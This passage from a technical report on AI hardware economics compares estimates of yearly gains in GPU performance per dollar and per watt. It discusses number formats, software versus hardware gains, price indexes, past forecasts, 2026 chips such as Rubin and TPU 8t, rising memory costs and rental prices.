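Fixing the response speed therefore makes a comparison fair, but the gain still depends on the speed chosen. Users who need very fast answers may gain as much as the last row shows, while those who run jobs overnight gain much less. NVIDIA reports gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt across three models. In training, where response speed doesn't matter, Vera Rubin was at most twice as fast per GPU as the GB300, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, a Russian report on the latest round of training benchmarks.

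### Separating hardware from software

Some of the measured gains come from software rather than new chips. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) reports that H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 in BF16 went from 34% of their peak speed in January 2024 to 54% in December, which made training almost 1.6 times as fast on the same hardware. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that, in the latest MLPerf training results, software alone produced gains of 20% to 85% on NVIDIA's chips and about 20% on AMD's.

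The effect of software varies more in inference. Lambda, a cloud company, got 9% more throughput from its B200s on a small Llama model through software alone. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis tests of Blackwell Ultra, the generation of the GB300, in which throughput per GPU doubled at some response speeds in about four months.

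Better storage can also raise output without new GPUs. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA and Nebius ran coding sessions for eight hours on a server with eight B300s. When the server kept old conversation caches in shared flash storage, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as when it kept them only in the GPUs' own memory. Without the flash storage, 60% of the prompt processing repeated work the server had already done.

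Software can reverse the ranking of two chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, from July 2026, shows that when each user gets 75 tokens a second on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B200 produces 255 tokens a second and a B300 produces 247. The B300 has 1.5 times the B200's peak FP4 speed, but it was running the open-source program SGLang, while the B200 was running NVIDIA's own serving software. The result therefore doesn't show that the older B200 is the better GPU. At 100 tokens a second for each user, the B300 was ahead.

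Changing one thing at a time separates the two effects. Running old and new software on the same machine measures the software gain. Running both machines with current software, using the same model, number format and response speed, measures the hardware gain. The total gain is the product of the two.

If a new chip trains a model 2.5 times as fast as an H100 did in January 2024, the hardware gain is only about 1.6 times (2.5 / 1.6), because newer software had made the H100 itself 1.6 times as fast by December of that year. That gain would be just enough to justify a GB200, which SemiAnalysis estimated had to be 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to match it on total cost. Published comparisons often don't separate hardware gains from software gains. For instance, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia claims software and hardware upgrades allow Blackwell Ultra GB300 to dominate* reports a 45% advantage for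 the GB300 over the GB200 on the DeepSeek R1 model, but that figure combines new hardware with newer software.

Even careful tests leave some doubt about how much the hardware has improved, because software for a new chip is immature at first. In mid-2025 SemiAnalysis found that nobody was yet running the largest training jobs on the GB200, partly for that reason. Testing two chips on the same date favors the older one, whose software has had longer to improve. Testing each a year after its release removes that advantage, but the newer chip's result then includes general software advances that would also have helped the older one. The hardware gain probably lies between the two results.

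## Why the estimates differ and how robust they are

Published rates differ mainly because analysts treat number formats and tensor cores differently and start their data in different years. Each of these choices can change a yearly rate by 20 percentage points or more, while adjusting for inflation changes it by three or four. There is no good evidence that leading chips have improved faster than the rest of the industry, either per dollar or per watt.

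### The estimates side by side

The table converts the main estimates to yearly gains in performance. All count each chip or system equally except Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, which weights chips by spending. The intervals are 95% for the 2022 study and 90% for the others. "Real" marks prices adjusted for inflation.

| Estimate | Chips | Years | Format | Price or power | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
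| **Per dollar** | | | | | | |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Release price | 33% | 29–36% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 used in ML research | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Release price | 40% | 25–57% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 with the best value of their month | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Release price | 26% | 22–31% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 with FP16 data | 2006–2021 | FP16 | Release price | 35% | 21–51% |
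| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 ML chips | 2010–2023 | FP32 | Release or rental price, real | 39% | 27–54% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | General GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Release price, real | 32% | – |
| Baily and colleagues, 2025 | NVIDIA and AMD cards | – | FP32 | Release price | 24–32% | – |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Probably 4 NVIDIA flagships | 2016–2022 | Probably FP16 | One-eighth of a server, real | 30% | – |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP16 | Release price | 41% | 38–44% |
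| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP32, then TF32 | Release price | 31% | 28–34% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 18 fastest of their year | 2007–2025 | FP16 | Release price | 37% | 32–43% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data-center GPUs | 2016–2024 | FP16 | Release price | 43% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data-center GPUs | 2016–2024 | Lowest on each chip | Release price | 69% | – |
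| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Highest TPP | Chip price, real | 49% | 36–66% |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | 57 leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 16-bit | Whole system, real | about 30% | 19–45% |
| **Per watt** | | | | | | |
| Sun and colleagues, 2019 | GPUs of all kinds | from 2000 | General units | Rated power | 19–26% | – |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 ML chips | 2010–2023 | FP32 | Rated power | 26% | 23–29% |
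| Epoch AI, 2023 | General GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Rated power | 29% | – |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading chips | to 2024 | FP16 | Rated power | 40% | – |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 102 data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP16 | Rated power | 55% | 52–59% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 102 data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP32, then TF32 | Rated power | 45% | 42–48% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 18 fastest of their year | 2007–2025 | FP16 | Rated power | 55% | 49–61% |
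| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data-center GPUs | 2016–2024 | FP16 | Rated power | 45% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data-center GPUs | 2016–2024 | Lowest on each chip | Rated power | 72% | – |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | 57 leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 16-bit | Whole system | 34% | 25–43% |
| **Speed alone** | | | | | | |
| Huang, 2024 | P100 and B200 | 2016–2024 | FP16, then FP4 with sparsity | None | 139% | – |

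Many of the per-dollar rates are close to 30%, but part of that agreement is accidental. Three of them measure different quantities, so none confirms the others: 33% for all GPUs, 31% in the MIT study, which includes a switch to TF32, and 30% for flagships when the price includes a share of a server.

### How much each choice matters

Some studies give two rates calculated the same way except for one choice, and others publish enough data to calculate a second rate. The table shows the effect of each choice, estimated from these pairs.

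| Choice | Where the comparison comes from | Change in the yearly rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest format on each chip instead of FP16 | Zheng and colleagues' GPUs | +26 per dollar, +27 per watt |
| Counting the first jump to tensor cores | MIT's fastest GPU of each year | +20 per dollar, +23 per watt |
| Starting with the P100 instead of the V100 | Four NVIDIA flagships, server prices | +21 per dollar |
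| Counting chips equally instead of by spending | Epoch AI's sales data | +17 per dollar |
| Server price instead of chip price | P100 and H100 | +7 to +19 per dollar |
| Leading or ML chips instead of a broad group | 2022, 2023 and MIT studies | −7 to +7 per dollar, −3 to 0 per watt |
| Adjusting for inflation | Epoch AI's sales data | +4 per dollar |

These effects can't be added together, because growth rates multiply and some of the choices overlap. For example, starting with the P100 matters mostly because the data then include the arrival of tensor cores.

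The use of fewer bits accounts for the whole difference between the rates that Zheng and colleagues found for FP16 and for the lowest-precision format. The move from 16 to 4 bits between 2016 and 2024 added a factor of about 1.19 a year. Multiplying their FP16 rate of 1.43 by 1.19 gives 1.70, almost exactly their rate for the lowest-precision format.

Tensor cores also explain most of the gap between MIT's 55% improvement per watt and Epoch AI's 26% for ML chips in FP32, since MIT's rate falls to about 32% without the eightfold jump.

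How much such a jump raises a fitted rate depends on when the data begin. If chips are spread evenly over T years and all of them become F times as fast after a fraction p of that time, the earlier formula for the rise in slope simplifies to

6 × p × (1 − p) × ln F / T

The next table applies this formula to data that end in 2025, with an eightfold jump in 2017 and 20% growth in every other year.

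| First year of data | Fitted yearly rate | Rate from first chip to last |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 42% | 35% |
| 2012 | 51% | 41% |
| 2016 | 38% | 51% |
| 2018 | 20% | 20% |

The underlying progress is the same in every row, but the fitted rate ranges from 20% to 51%. When the jump falls near the middle of the data, the fitted line is too steep and overstates the total gain. The line reflects little of the jump if it comes right after the start.

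A better model for such data adds a separate term for the jump:

ln E = a + b·t + c·D

Here D is 1 for chips with tensor cores and 0 for the rest, so c measures the jump and b measures the growth before and after it. But D and t rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the jump comes halfway through the data and the scatter around the line stays the same, adding D doubles the standard error of b.

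Weighting by spending matters most when chips with small sales have unusual performance per dollar. If each row in Epoch AI's quarterly sales table counted equally, the fitted rate would be 66% instead of 49%. Much of the difference comes from Amazon's Trainium2, which first appears in early 2024 with 0.3% of spending and more than four times the H100's performance per dollar. In that quarter, the unweighted average rises by 74% and the spending-weighted average by 6%.

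The effect of using server prices will probably shrink, because GPUs already make up most of a server's price. At the prices behind the 30% rate, a P100 cost about 35% of the server price per GPU, and an H100 about 75%. Even if the rest of the server cost nothing, that percentage could rise only to 100%.

### Do leading chips improve faster?

Whether leading chips improve faster than the broader group depends on how a study picks them, and no selection rule gives them a statistically clear advantage. Each cell in the table below lists the rate for the leading or ML chips first, then the rate for the broader group.

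| Rule for picking chips | Broader group | Per dollar | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FP32 speed per dollar each month (2022) | All GPUs | 26% / 33% | – |
| Used in milestone ML papers (2022) | All GPUs | 40% / 33% | – |
| Used in notable ML experiments (2023) | General GPUs | 39% / 32% | 26% / 29% |
| Fastest each year, FP16 (MIT) | NVIDIA data-center GPUs | 37% / 41% | 55% / 55% |
| Fastest each year, FP32 and TF32 (MIT) | NVIDIA data-center GPUs | 28% / 31% | 45% / 45% |

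Only the chips that researchers chose for ML improved faster per dollar, and in both studies the difference is smaller than its standard error. Among the fastest GPUs, higher prices and power use offset the extra speed.

A falling number of competing cards could explain part of the slower rate for the best card of each month. The 2022 study had 470 cards and 57 monthly winners, or about eight cards for each winner. If values are normally distributed, the best of eight cards is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03 above. If the number of competitors fell from eight to four over 15 years and the standard deviation of ln E was 0.5, the slope for the winners would be 0.013 per year lower without any difference in technology. That is more than a quarter of the gap between the slopes for the top cards and all GPUs.

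Rahman's estimate of 40% a year per watt for leading chips counts FP16 on tensor cores, while the 29% for general GPUs counts FP32 on general units, so the gap between them doesn't show a clear lead for leading chips. NVIDIA put tensor cores in data-center GPUs first, so those GPUs did gain earlier. But gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 also have tensor cores, and a fair comparison would count them for both groups.

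### What the intervals leave out

Many entries in these datasets share a design with other entries, so they are not independent evidence. Del Sozzo and colleagues list six versions of NVIDIA's K40 from the early 2010s. The 2022 study treated two of them, the K40c and K40d, as one product because their specifications are essentially identical. The Hopper boards in the MIT data all use one chip design with 18,432 FP32 units, of which either 16,896 or 14,592 are switched on. Disabling some units lets NVIDIA sell chips that have manufacturing defects.

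A standard correction shows how much this matters. If each design has m versions and their deviations from the line have a correlation of ρ, the true standard error is larger by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The 68 GPUs with prices belong to 12 generations, an average of about 5.7 per generation. The correlation between GPUs of the same generation is unknown. If it were 0.5, the standard error would be 1.8 times as large as with no correlation, and the interval for FP16 speed per dollar would widen from 38–44% to about 35–47%.

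The studies also share sources, mainly the collection by Sun and colleagues and Epoch AI's hardware dataset. An error in a widely used price, such as the P100's, can affect several estimates.

Missing prices are another problem because they are not missing at random. The news reports and price archives that Epoch AI uses are more likely to cover well-known products, and the priced GPUs in the 2022 data tended to be the faster ones. The MIT data have the opposite bias. They include prices for 41 of the 55 GPUs with ordinary graphics memory (75%), but for only 27 of the 47 with high-bandwidth memory (57%), the type used in the flagships that train large models.

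Leaving out the 20 unpriced GPUs with high-bandwidth memory probably has little effect on MIT's growth rate. They make up roughly a third of the GPUs released since 2016. If each offered 20% less speed per dollar than the trend, including them would lower the average for those years by about 7% and the fitted rate by about one percentage point.

A changing mix of products can also create or hide a trend, and the MIT data contain an example of each. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8% a year across all GPUs, faster than among GPUs with ordinary graphics memory (4.6%) or high-bandwidth memory alone. The extra growth came from NVIDIA's shift toward high-bandwidth memory, which offers more bandwidth per dollar. The same shift hid part of the progress in memory capacity per dollar, which grew 9.0% a year across all GPUs but faster within each memory type (11.4% for ordinary memory).

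None of the published intervals accounts for the variation caused by the choices compared above. The interval for MIT's 41% is six points wide, but the estimate for the same GPUs is 31% in FP32 and 50% in FP16 with sparsity.

### Following one product or pricing each feature

Economists who measure inflation have to separate price changes from changes in the mix of products. One standard tool, the matched-model index, tracks each product's price from one month or quarter to the next and averages the changes across products. It never compares one chip with another, so it doesn't change when buyers move to a better chip.

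Such an index captures technical progress only indirectly, by recording the price cuts that sellers normally have to make on old chips when better ones come out. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut the posted price within a year on every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but on only about 20% of those it introduced after 2009. Intel may have been earning more from older chips, or its posted prices may no longer have reflected what buyers paid.

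The official US price index for processors, which used matched models, fell only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the index that Byrne and colleagues preferred fell 42% a year. Performance per dollar therefore rose 6% a year by the official index and 72% a year by theirs.

The same problem would arise with AI chips. A matched-model index calculated from the individually listed chips in Epoch AI's sales data would show a gain of about 7% a year, almost three percentage points of which are general inflation. Epoch AI assumes one fixed price for nearly every chip, so the index misses the gain from replacing the H100 with Blackwell. In early 2025 the GB200 offered 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. If the H100's price had fallen enough to match, the index would have recorded that gain.

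The index Byrne and colleagues preferred is hedonic, which means it puts a price on each feature of a product. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) describes the method as a regression of prices on product characteristics. In its common "time-dummy" form, the regression is

ln p = a + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + δ_t

where p is a chip's price, the x's are its features and δ_t is a separate constant for each period. The β's show what buyers pay for each feature, and the change in δ_t shows how the price of a chip with unchanged features moves.

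The trend lines for AI chips are a simplified version of this regression. Fitting a line to the logarithm of speed divided by price assumes that price rises in proportion to peak speed and that buyers pay nothing for memory or links between chips. If a GPU with twice the speed instead sold for only 1.6 times as much, the price of a GPU of constant quality in MIT's data would have fallen about 17% a year, rather than the 29% that corresponds to a 41% annual gain in speed per dollar.

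Hedonic indexes can also disagree widely. Byrne and colleagues found that prices fell much more slowly after 2004 when they measured quality by technical features such as clock speed instead of benchmark scores. They explained that clock speeds had stopped rising while Intel kept improving performance in other ways. In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020), Flamm built an index from detailed chip features and found that price declines had slowed markedly over the previous decade. Flamm, who also co-wrote the MIT study, attributed the rapid fall in Byrne and colleagues' benchmark-based index to features missing from their regression.

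Dividing performance by price gives an estimate between the two extremes. By Byrne and colleagues' figures, benchmark performance rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, and the average posted price of new chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Together these imply that performance per dollar rose about 45% a year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics later rebuilt the model to understand the 42% figure. It then announced that the official index would use a hedonic model for desktop processors (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2018). The hedonic model's features include the number of cores, clock speeds, cache size and thermal design power, so it follows the technical approach that Byrne and colleagues had argued against.

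The dispute matters for AI chips because Flamm also found that the effect of each feature on performance varies greatly from one benchmark to another. The GB300's improvement over the H100 also depends on the measure used. It has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed but about 25 times its modeled capacity for serving AI agents. A hedonic index based on serving agents' requests would therefore show much faster progress than one based on peak speed.

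Even a good price index would not isolate technical progress, because prices also depend on profit margins. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that shrinking markups at Intel contributed to the rapid fall in processor prices in the 1990s. Conversely, a rise in NVIDIA's margins would make AI chips seem to improve more slowly than they did.

None of the chip studies in the first table estimates a separate price for each feature, and most lack the data to do so. Cloud computing researchers have had the same problem. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Coyle and Nguyen had too few observations for a hedonic regression, which prices features separately, so they divided Amazon's cloud prices by a unit of performance.

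A matched-model index would need regularly collected prices from actual sales and the number of chips sold at each price. Some of this data is starting to appear. WatersTechnology's *New GPU indexes to provide transparency into AI compute* reports that the company Silicon Data has launched separate indexes for the H100 and A100. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* describes a daily median price for complete air-cooled servers with eight NVIDIA GPUs. But it uses sellers' asking prices, which may differ from what buyers pay, as may have been true of Intel's posted prices.

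A hedonic index would also need chips whose features vary more independently. Speed, memory and link bandwidth have mostly risen together, so a regression on a dozen chip generations can't reliably separate what buyers pay for each. Products that differ in only one respect would help. For instance, the price difference between the H100 and H200 at the same date would show roughly what buyers pay for larger and faster memory.

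## How well past trends predicted later chips

Two analyses from the early 2020s estimated that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. Later chips have kept up with that pace for developers who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, but 16-bit performance per dollar has fallen well behind it. In 2026 a memory shortage pushed prices up. The newest chips still deliver more 8-bit speed per dollar of purchase price than their predecessors, but renting the same speed has become more expensive.

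### The forecasts of 2020 and 2022

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, which depends partly on how fast computation gets cheaper. As Epoch AI quotes it, the report assumed that effective FLOP/s per dollar would double roughly every 2.5 years around 2025, which is growth of 32% a year. Cotra's estimate for 2008 to 2018 was slower, at one doubling every three to four years. Cotra also expected the price of computation to level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude from 2020, which would take about 50 years at one doubling every 2.5 years.

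Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 2022 trend for all GPUs, a doubling every 2.46 years, was almost the same, although they presented it as a description of the past. They made their forecast in a second piece, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, and it covers speed alone. It uses 1,948 GPUs and counts FP32 without tensor cores. Two features explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed:

log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)

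The number of cores had grown 29% a year, and process size (the manufacturing generation in nanometers, a rough stand-in for transistor size) had shrunk 14% a year. Putting both rates into the equation gives a 34% annual increase in speed, four-fifths of it from the added cores. For top GPUs, the projection used a longer doubling time of 2.69 years (29% a year).

The forecast then added two limits. Transistors stop shrinking at a size near or above 0.7 nanometers, not much wider than a silicon atom. After that, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors per core, down to a minimum that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu based on past chips. In 1,000 simulated futures, the median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Speed stopped growing between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The model left out 3D chip designs and any successor to today's transistors.

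The piece also estimates that the final GPUs would do 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This seems to be a mistake, because one such GPU would do that many operations in total over three years. The calculation apparently leaves out the GPU's price. Dividing by a price of $10,000 would give 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has now reached the projected range, with a listed FP32 speed of 130 TFLOP/s (1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s). But FP32 speed has risen only 1.9-fold in the about four years since the H100, compared with a projected 2.8-fold. Rubin also combines two large dies, each no faster in FP32 than an H100.

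Transistors have not stopped shrinking, so the projected limits can't explain this slowdown. NVIDIA has used the space for tensor cores instead. Rubin's tensor cores do 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16, four times the top of the range at which GPUs were projected to level off. The projection may still turn out to be roughly right for FP32 speed, but it is of little use for predicting the speed that matters for AI.

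Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also argued that larger GPUs would raise speed without raising performance per dollar, and this has held for FP32. Morgan Stanley estimates that NVIDIA will charge large cloud companies $55,000 for a Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. At that price, Rubin would offer 6% more FP32 speed per dollar than an H100 did at $30,000 in 2023, whereas the 2022 trend implies a threefold gain. FP32 speed per dollar has stalled for gaming cards too. The RTX 5090 launched in 2025 at $1,999 and does about 105 TFLOP/s, so its speed per dollar is almost exactly the same as the RTX 4090's 52 GFLOP/s.

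### The trend against newer chips

Comparing tensor-core performance throughout is a fairer test for AI. The next table shows how much more performance per dollar each later chip offers than the A100 of 2020, the leading ML chip in the last years covered by the 2022 study. Epoch AI's sales data imply a price of about $12,000 for the A100. The trend column assumes a doubling every 2.46 years, and the 8-bit and 4-bit columns compare later chips' speeds at those precisions with the A100's 16-bit speed.

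| Chip | On sale | Price | 2022 trend | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Late 2022 | $30,000 | 2.0× | 1.3× | 2.5× | – |
| GB200 | Late 2024 | $37,000 | 3.6× | 2.6× | 5.2× | 10× |
| GB300 | Mid-2025 | $42,000 | 4.2× | 2.3× | 4.6× | 14× |
| Rubin | Late 2026 | $55,000 | 5.9× | 2.8× | 12× | 24× |

At 16 bits, every chip is far below the trend. The A100's price is uncertain, but starting from the V100 instead gives a similar result. Zheng and colleagues report that the V100 cost $92 per TFLOP/s. Using that figure, 16-bit speed per dollar doubled every 3.3 years from the V100 to the GB300.

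In 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is about 10% above the trend. Epoch AI's statement that the Blackwell family continues the 2.5-year doubling is therefore right only for developers who switched from 16 to 8 bits. The same is true of Cotra's assumption, which implies a 4.1-fold gain by mid-2025, although the word "effective" in it arguably allows for the switch, since what matters is how much work a model gets done.

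In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu called doubling times for performance per dollar below two years or above three implausible. Their claim covered the years up to 2021, so later chips can't strictly refute it, but some later doubling times have been shorter than two years and others longer than three. From the A100 to the GB300, performance per dollar doubled every 4.3 years at 16 bits, every 2.3 years with a move to 8 bits, and every 1.4 years with a move to 4 bits. Epoch AI's sales-weighted rate of 49% a year means a doubling every 1.7 years, not counting the gain from using fewer bits.

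### The chips of 2026

Rubin's speed gains over the GB300 vary widely by number format. NVIDIA lists it at 1.6 times the 16-bit speed, 3.5 times the 8-bit speed and 2.3 times the 4-bit speed for training. Its listed 4-bit speed is 35 PFLOP/s for training and 50 PFLOP/s for inference (a PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s). Tom's Hardware gives Rubin's memory as 288 gigabytes, the same as the GB300's, with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second.

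Google announced two chips in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, says a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips has nearly three times the performance of the previous generation's. But the new pod's 121 exaFLOP/s is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the older pod's 42.5 exaFLOP/s (Techzine, *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference*, 2026) is for 8-bit. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits reduces the gain to 1.4 times. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more systems in November, for a total of four in one year.

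Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* lists Google's TPU 8t at 12.6 PFLOP/s in FP4. It lists the MI455X, from AMD's MI400 series, at 40 PFLOP/s with 432 gigabytes of memory, 50% more than Rubin. There are no reliable prices for these chips, but the TPU 8t would match Rubin's 4-bit training speed per dollar at about $20,000, and the MI455X at about $63,000. Google paid about $4,100 for each TPU v6e, so the 8t could well be the better value for Google despite being much slower.

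The gain per watt also depends on the number format. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, a Chinese news report on estimates by the research firm Bernstein, puts a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at 220 kilowatts. Blackwell racks usually draw 120 to 140 kilowatts, so a Rubin rack needs 1.6 to 1.8 times as much power. Rubin therefore does about twice as many 8-bit operations per watt as a GB300 or GB200, but no more 16-bit operations per watt.

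Bernstein lists 8-bit speeds of 2,520 PFLOP/s for the Rubin rack and 720 PFLOP/s for the Blackwell rack, but these are NVIDIA's 4-bit figures for Rubin and the GB200. The ratio of 3.5 is still correct because it is the same for both formats.

Power per GPU is less certain when measured across a whole site. Bernstein's figures imply about 3.9 kilowatts of site power for each Rubin GPU, whereas NVIDIA says 100 megawatts can support 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts each. Using NVIDIA's figure would make efficiency more than 50% higher, which exceeds most estimates of a year's progress.

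### More expensive memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Bernstein put the price of HBM4, the type used in Rubin, at $16.60 a gigabyte in June 2026 and expects about $53 by 2027. That would raise the memory cost of a 288-gigabyte GPU from about $4,800 to $15,300. Exame's *Novo sistema de IA da Nvidia terá custo recorde por rack* (2026) quotes Bernstein's view that NVIDIA will probably pass the increase on to customers rather than accept a lower margin.

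Morgan Stanley estimates that a whole Rubin rack costs $7.8 million and Bernstein estimates $9.1 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Bernstein lists HBM separately from the $55,000 GPU, so a GPU with its memory would cost about $70,000. The table shows Rubin's performance per dollar relative to the GB300 at these prices.

| Price used | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
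| GPU, $55,000 against $42,000 | 1.2× | 2.7× | 1.8× |
| GPU with memory, $70,000 against $42,000 | 1.0× | 2.1× | 1.4× |
| Rack, $7.8 million against $4 million | 0.8× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Rack, $9.1 million against $4 million | 0.7× | 1.5× | 1.0× |

Performance per dollar still rises at 8 bits in every case. At 4 bits, Bernstein's rack price cancels nearly all the gain, and at 16 bits Rubin has lower performance per dollar than its predecessor at both rack prices. The rack comparison is slightly biased against Rubin, because a GB300 rack would also cost more at 2027 memory prices.

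NVIDIA may respond to high memory prices by using less memory. The brokerage GF Securities reported that NVIDIA was cutting the memory in its Rubin racks, which could almost halve the related costs, according to TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026). Rubin can also store each weight in about 3.1 bits and expand it to 8 bits for the multiplication. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculate in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that this would shrink the weights of the Kimi K3 model by 394 gigabytes compared with a common 4-bit format. At $53 a gigabyte, that would save about $21,000 of HBM for each copy of the model.

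Tests on real workloads also show gains, though much smaller ones than NVIDIA advertises. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that a Rubin rack produces tokens at about a tenth of the GB200's cost. Ibarra and colleagues find that the largest multiples in NVIDIA's comparison come from using GB200 results from 2025. Against a GB200 with July 2026 software, they find Rubin about 1.5 times cheaper per token at up to 100 tokens a second for each user, and three times cheaper at 200. Their Rubin results come from the cloud company CoreWeave, which ran an older model, DeepSeek R1, on a pre-production rack.

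Owning and running a GPU, including electricity and the data center, costs an estimated $3.57 an hour for Rubin and $1.84 for the GB200. At these costs, Rubin's peak speed per dollar is 1.8 times the GB200's at 8 bits but 18% lower at 16 bits.

### Rising rents

Rental prices rose in 2026, even for old chips. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report using Silicon Data's figures, says the price of renting an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn data showing that by October, rents were up 35% for the year for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200.

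Rental prices depend on the measure. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Silicon Data shows B200 prices rising less than 20% by August, far below Ornn's figure for October. Part of the difference may be a real increase in the fall, since EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 in late November.

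Using a single company's price list avoids mixing indexes. The cloud company Nebius raised its rates on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The last two columns divide each GPU's dense 8-bit speed by its hourly price.

| GPU | Old price per hour | New price per hour | TFLOP/s per hourly dollar, old | TFLOP/s per hourly dollar, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
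| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 514 | 440 |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 440 | 366 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 629 | 529 |

A price increase immediately cut speed per dollar by 14% to 17% for customers who kept the same GPU. Customers who switched from an H100 at the old price to a B200 at the new price gained only 3%, because the increase offset most of the improvement from a new generation of chips. The H200, which differs from the H100 only in its memory, costs 20% more to rent.

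The likely cause is scarcity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand for tokens grow about tenfold. Trends based on launch prices don't capture such swings.

Higher rents benefit owners because old chips stay worth running for longer. Some companies had argued for a three-year useful life in accounting, while others wanted a longer one. A chip that runs for six years does twice as much computation per dollar of purchase price as one retired after three. Chip lifespan therefore matters for Cotra's forecast, which was about the total computation a dollar buys rather than speed per dollar.

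### What a different rate does to AI forecasts

Computation becomes a thousand times cheaper in 25 years at Cotra's 32% a year, and in 17 years at 49%. The hardware rate also affects estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computation a task needs as methods improve. Researchers often can't observe this directly, so they divide the total fall in the price of AI performance by the part due to hardware.

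Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) did this for April 2024 to November 2025 in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, then regressed the logarithm of that cost on the model's score and the date. To keep changes in profit margins out of the result, they looked at open-weight models, which face more competition because any provider can run them. They also kept only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost.

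For these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 4.60-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, and 4.68-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied these figures by 0.7, because they read Rahman's 30% gain as a 30% fall in cost, equivalent to a 43% gain. The table shows how much of the fall is left to attribute to algorithms at different rates of hardware improvement.

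| Yearly hardware gain per dollar | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in Rahman's title | 3.5× | 3.6× |
| 43%, as Gundlach and colleagues used | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 49%, the sales-weighted rate | 3.1× | 3.1× |
| 78%, the sales-weighted rate from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 | 2.6× | 2.6× |

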